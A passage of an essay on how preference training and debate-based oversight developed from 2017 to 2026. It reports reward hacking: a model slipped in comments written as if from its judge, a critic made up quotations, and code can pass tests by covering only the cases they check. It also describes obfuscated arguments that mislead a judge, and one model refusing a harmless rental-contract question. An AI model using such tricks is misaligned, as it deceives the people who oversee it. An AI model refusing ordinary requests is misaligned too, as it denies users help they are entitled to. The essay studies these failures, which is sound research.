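The batched approach to collecting human labels prevailed over the continuous one. Ouyang and colleagues note that they can repeat their loop by collecting new comparisons of the best current policy's answers, but in practice most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. In its basic form, DPO goes further and learns from a fixed set of comparisons without generating any text during training, so researchers can reuse published datasets. But if the policy starts to produce text unlike any of the compared answers, labelers have no chance to mark it down. The Atari agents with frozen reward models had the same problem.

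Judgements of the current policy's own output came back once a machine could supply them. The *MatrixReward* experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO in which the policy writes several answers to each request and learns from how each compares with the group's average. The policy writes eight answers to each of 2,560 training requests on each of three passes through the data, or 61,440 answers in total. The machine judge can evaluate all of them, whereas in 2019 people saw only a small share of what the policy wrote.

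Training with a fixed judge and rubric is only partly online. The judge scores the policy's latest answers but isn't updated on them, and the rubrics are written before training. If the policy finds a trick that the judge misses, the judge will keep rewarding it, whereas the labelers in 2017 could vote against new tricks as they appeared.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty lasted best of the 2019 additions to preference training. To test what it protects against, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. With weaker penalties, the reward model's predicted scores kept rising but labelers preferred the summaries less often, and eventually summaries with higher predicted scores were worse. The policy is quite sensitive to the penalty coefficient,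 $\beta$. One policy trained with $\beta = 0.10$ ended at a KL divergence of 3.8 from its starting point, and a similar one trained with $\beta = 0.05$ ended at 19.

But divergence is only a rough measure of the danger. The team also tried a method with no reinforcement learning, in which the supervised model writes $N$ summaries and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.2 for 512 summaries. At the same average reward, labelers found its summaries about as good as PPO's, although PPO had moved further from the supervised model, so some of that movement made the summaries neither better nor worse.

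DPO has no separate penalty term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it keeps the constraint by comparing the model with the reference model. In 2026, Lambert still includes the penalty in the standard formula and names over-optimisation as the main difficulty of RLHF.

As another safeguard, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary next-token training on the pretraining data into InstructGPT's training. InstructGPT had become worse than GPT-3 at some standard language tests, such as translating from French, and the added training greatly reduced these losses without lowering labelers' approval.

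### Rewards checked by a program

The largest change since 2019 is the return of rewards that a program can compute. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. Lambert says the method got its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in 2024 from Tülu 3, an open model he worked on. DeepSeek's R1 made it popular the following year. The reinforcement learning algorithms are the same as for RLHF, but there is no reward model to train or exploit, so developers can run the training for much longer. Olmo 3.1's developers had to stop a run after about 28 days on 224 processors, while its results were still improving.

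In 2017, Christiano and colleagues set out to train agents without rewards computed by a program, and used such rewards only to test their method. These rewards now drive some of the most valuable training. One reason is that a pretrained model can already solve some mathematics problems, so it can learn from having its answers checked.

Lambert calls these rewards exact, as opposed to the proxy a reward model provides. That is true of a sum with one right answer but less true of code, because tests are also a hand-written reward. A program can pass them by handling only the cases they cover, much as a robot could earn points for backward rotation by rolling along the floor. An exact check removes one reason for the KL penalty, which is that a learned reward is reliable only near its training data. Another reason still applies, which is to keep the policy writing readable and varied text.

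Most requests have no such check, so developers combine methods. Kimi K2 trained on pass-or-fail rewards for mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and on its own critiques for subjective tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines three scores for each answer: a rubric score, an overall score and the result of code that tests hard constraints. If a user asks for a poem of exactly twelve lines, for example, code can count the lines, but a judge still has to assess the poem's quality.

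### One score or many

In 2019, the method moved from scoring every step to giving the whole text one score, and that change has mostly lasted. Lambert lists one reward per response as typical in 2026 of both RLHF and training in which a program checks the output.

Some researchers have tried to go back to judging smaller units. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics* (Lambert, 2024) mentions a popular 2023 OpenAI paper on process reward models, which score each step of a solution. These scores can show which line of a long proof went wrong, but somebody has to judge every step, while checking the final answer takes almost no effort.

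Rubrics are a partial compromise. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives separate rewards for a report's content, format and citation quality, and for the use of search tools, rather than for different parts of the text. It then adds these rewards together, so the agent still receives one number for the finished report.

### Agents that act over many steps

A chatbot's reply changes only the conversation, but when an agent edits files, searches the web or runs programs, each action affects what it sees next. In this respect it is more like the agents that played Atari games than the GPT-2 of 2019. A run can also take hundreds of steps, so it is again hard to tell which steps deserve credit for the result.

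So far, developers seem to have revived the 2017 setting without necessarily reviving its labelers. The developers of *Kimi K2.5* (2026) train its use of tools with program-checked rewards, and also let the model create helper agents and give them tasks. Where no program can check the outcome, researchers have begun to collect preferences between whole runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a set of such comparisons for testing reward models:

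1. Three AI judges score each run from 1 to 5 on a rubric, and the researchers take the median.
2. If the scores differ by two points or more, if two runs tie, or if the judges disagree about something critical such as safety, the run gets a further review. The researchers discard cases that remain unclear.
3. They turn the scores into pairs of a better and a worse run.
4. Another AI judge compares the two directly, and the pair stays only if it agrees.
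5. Two people independently choose the better run in a sample of the pairs, as an audit.

This reverses the order used in 2017, when people made choices and a network worked out scores from them. The models that produced the runs were not among the judges, which avoids the simplest bias, a model scoring its own runs too highly. People only check a sample, presumably because reading a long record of commands and results takes far longer than comparing two short Atari clips. Cutting the record into short pieces might not help much. Anyone can see a ball pass a paddle in a short clip, but whether deleting a file was wise may depend on what the agent read forty steps earlier.

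The method remained in use in its original setting, research on simulated and physical robots. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds on the 2017 method with an interactive tool meant to help people supply preferences faster. Users compare groups of behaviours rather than two at a time. In a test with expert users, the tool elicited 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. That saves effort, but the figure probably overstates the gain in information, because preferring one group to another yields many pairs at once, and these largely repeat the same judgement.

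Other researchers have replaced the person watching the clips with a model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses a model that handles both images and text to compare two trajectory segments. The model receives a written description of the task and the first, middle and last frames of each segment. It describes and compares the two sequences, and a second query turns that comparison into a choice. The researchers settled on three frames because one showed too little of the movement and thirty made each query slow. Such a model could still be misled by the robot hand that only seemed to grasp.

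*RoDiF* (2026) applies DPO to robot policies, using people's choices between two whole runs. To train each step from a single choice, it assumes that every action in the preferred run is likely to be better than the action at the same moment in the other. The 2017 model assumed less. It only added up the rewards in each clip, so a good moment could make up for a bad one. Suppose one robot drops a cup, picks it up and puts it on the shelf, while another carries its cup carefully but never reaches the shelf. A person would probably prefer the first run, and training would then treat dropping the cup as better than carrying it.

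## Whether the move to language served its safety purpose

The OpenAI group applied the 2017 method to text because they hoped that people could one day use language to supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. Developers still use the method, but that doesn't show whether the move to language served this purpose. The answer depends on how much debate and amplification have progressed since 2019, and on whether the work also brought powerful AI closer.

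### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019, while colleagues were finishing the GPT-2 experiments, part of the Reflection team began testing debate on people, in experiments that Irving had hired Beth Barnes to run. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect answers.

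Two people who understood a physics puzzle debated it in front of a judge who didn't, with one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge had to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

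At first the debaters took turns writing short messages, and the team planned to have online workers judge the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. A dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

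The team therefore made the debates more structured. Each debater made two to four brief claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt with just one disputed objection. This continued until the judge had only a narrow point to decide. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity by reinterpreting their earlier statements to suit the current round. The team then let debaters cross-examine a copy of their opponent from when the statement was made, so the copy couldn't know how the debate had gone since. An AI system is easy to copy this way, but with people the team had to approximate it, for example by having two people play each side.

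### A flaw that neither debater can find

The new rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity, but the researchers couldn't fix what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, though neither knows where.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes that nobody has published. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater says it does, and gives a proof that a standard test for such numbers is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and makes two claims:

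1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. It has no prime factor above $X$.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. The honest debater in the 2018 prime-counting example didn't have this problem because he knew the true counts.

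Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a mistake means little. They were more worried about the physics puzzles, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. To build one, the dishonest debater chooses a relevant claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He assumes the claim is true, uses it to support his answer, and repeats. If his answer is wrong, he will end up with many false claims supporting it, without knowing which ones they are.

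Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the error 1% of the time, so training would reward the dishonest debater the other 99%. Distrusting long arguments wouldn't help, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, and these had around 30 steps when less than half complete. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step.

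Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. If there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters might as well write out their full arguments and let a trained checker read them. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and that amplification probably has the same limitation.

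This finding supports the claim that realistic discussions reveal problems that puzzles and pictures of digits don't. But people did all the arguing, as Irving had suggested in March 2019, so the finding didn't depend on a fine-tuned GPT-2.

Later theoretical work changes the rules of debate. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater breaks the problem into claims and the other estimates how likely they are to be true, without having to find the false one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw under the older rules, and that the new rules aim to make such arguments a losing strategy. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the problem still had no good solution and would quite possibly affect any method of scalable oversight once AI systems are beyond what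 humans can reliably supervise.

### Tests with human and AI judges

In 2022 Irving told Filan that he still hadn't built the full system, in which debates run for many rounds. Since then, several groups have tested shorter debates.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for an assigned answer and the judge asked questions, there was no real change in the share (51% before, 49% after).

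Debate therefore helped, but 57.6% is only modestly above the 50% that judges choosing between two statements would get by guessing, and far below the 90% that Barnes's team wanted. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges may also be swayed by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative rhetoric moved 369 judges' verdicts on detective stories by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

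Carro and colleagues had mixed results with weaker AI models as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Such models may be poor substitutes for human judges. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that less capable models may be too limited in their reasoning about a debate, which would make the training signal very noisy.

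*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the debate version, a critic also agreed or disagreed with the answer. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

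| Debater | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objections. This pattern makes sense, since a critic that knows no more than the judge can add little, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

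Debate may not be the best way to use a second model, either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker AI judges were more accurate with a collaborative procedure than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

### Training with a critic

These experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, but the original plan was to use debate to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model that received no further training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

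Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, as with the frozen reward models in Atari. The model learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic, and 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them. In the debate version, the same network also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes against the solution. Accuracy then stayed near its peak. This stability matters most for tasks with no known answers, because nobody could tell when to stop training.

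The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The limit also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default result of debate training unless such limits are in place. Their results cover only mathematics, and they expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from plausible ones on questions of value.

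In 2019, Irving suggested starting with a short debate in which an answer is followed by one objection. There is less evidence that longer exchanges help. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In DeepMind's experiments, a rebuttal helped only when the researchers had weakened the judge.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that when models reason back and forth in a slightly adversarial way, they "can't get beyond a couple of turns" before their accuracy drops sharply. People can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. He concluded that experiments don't yet show what debates between superintelligent systems would be like. The two rebuttal results fit his view but don't prove it, because the judge may have needed only one good objection on those tasks.

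### Whether the work sped up AI

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. Until someone has built RLHF and seen how it fails, few people will be persuaded by a warning that it eventually will.

He acknowledges a good counterargument. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and succeeded only with later models, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to small models. He had expected debate and splitting up questions to produce interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but was off by "about 2 orders of magnitude". This weakens his case for the timing of the work more than his case for doing it at all.

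Christiano thought the harm from speeding up AI was small. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he saw as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, since the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. DeepMind had also trained language models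 on human preferences by 2022, but Irving led that team, so this doesn't show that the method would have spread without the original group.

Christiano answered that the chat interface and easy access mattered much more. People hadn't noticed how good language models had become until ChatGPT suddenly let them see for themselves. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good conversations, and that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 anyway. As evidence, he compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He considered the difference real but modest.

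This comparison mostly shows what a reward model and PPO add, because both models learned from human judgements. As another commenter pointed out, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about what would have happened if nobody had trained language models on human judgements.

Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, notorious for its aggressive replies. He had read a guess that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and thought this showed that RLHF determined whether a chatbot was a viable product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF didn't. A further suggestion, which may reconcile the two views, was that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good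 answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, which would matter to a company worried about its reputation.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they discussed total investment. Habryka put AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of that size. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards AGI, and he gave some weight to a much larger effect on the race between companies. These estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole, so the 2017 and 2019 work would account for only a fraction of them, which neither man had a way to measure.

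Irving had already told Filan in 2022 that methods for getting powerful behaviour from weak human feedback also make AI more capable, and that his work therefore risked accelerating AGI. He felt "sort of forced into" it because he saw no way to solve alignment without such methods.

### A reason to build larger models

The safety work may also have sped up AI by giving OpenAI a reason to build larger models. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. He had given the journalist Karen Hao a similar reason for GPT-2 in 2019. According to her 2025 book on OpenAI, he told her that the team wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, and GPT-1 was too limited.

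"The whole reason" is probably an exaggeration. Another co-founder added that the team also studied scaling to forecast AI progress and to get people to take safety seriously. According to Hao, Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as large as possible to increase OpenAI's lead over its competitors. Still, Christiano's defence looks weaker if safety research was even part of the motive for scaling. He wrote that the stronger case against the safety researchers concerned their role in training language models, "not the RLHF stuff", but for GPT-2 that role was closely connected to the RLHF work.

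Irving helped promote language models too. In early 2019 he wrote a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI", which he had promised Amodei the year before. Later, at DeepMind, he circulated a memo from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models, according to Hao.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Irving and Amodei already disagreed about how much supervision future systems would need. Irving told 80,000 Hours that they sketched the question on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled up would generalise to good behaviour. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere between human-level and superintelligent systems. All the training data would come from before that change, so nobody could be sure whether the model would behave well after it. Amodei might describe his position differently.

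If Amodei was right, people could train models mainly on tasks they can judge and expect the good behaviour to carry over to harder ones, so debate and amplification would matter less. In Irving's view, supervision also has to work on tasks that people can't judge, where obfuscated arguments are still an unsolved problem.

Irving partly based his view on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. The team had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write horribly racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a much more capable model would surely apply the same rule to both. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability, but said that current models still make many mistakes. For example, when he recently asked Anthropic's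 Claude Fable about his rental contract, it treated the question as a possible cyberattack.

He also described two more recent results. Models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise dictators, while OpenAI found that training on good behaviour can improve a model's behaviour more widely. Both results show that training on narrow tasks can change a model's general character, for better or worse. But they come from models that people can still largely supervise, so they don't settle what happens when people no longer can.
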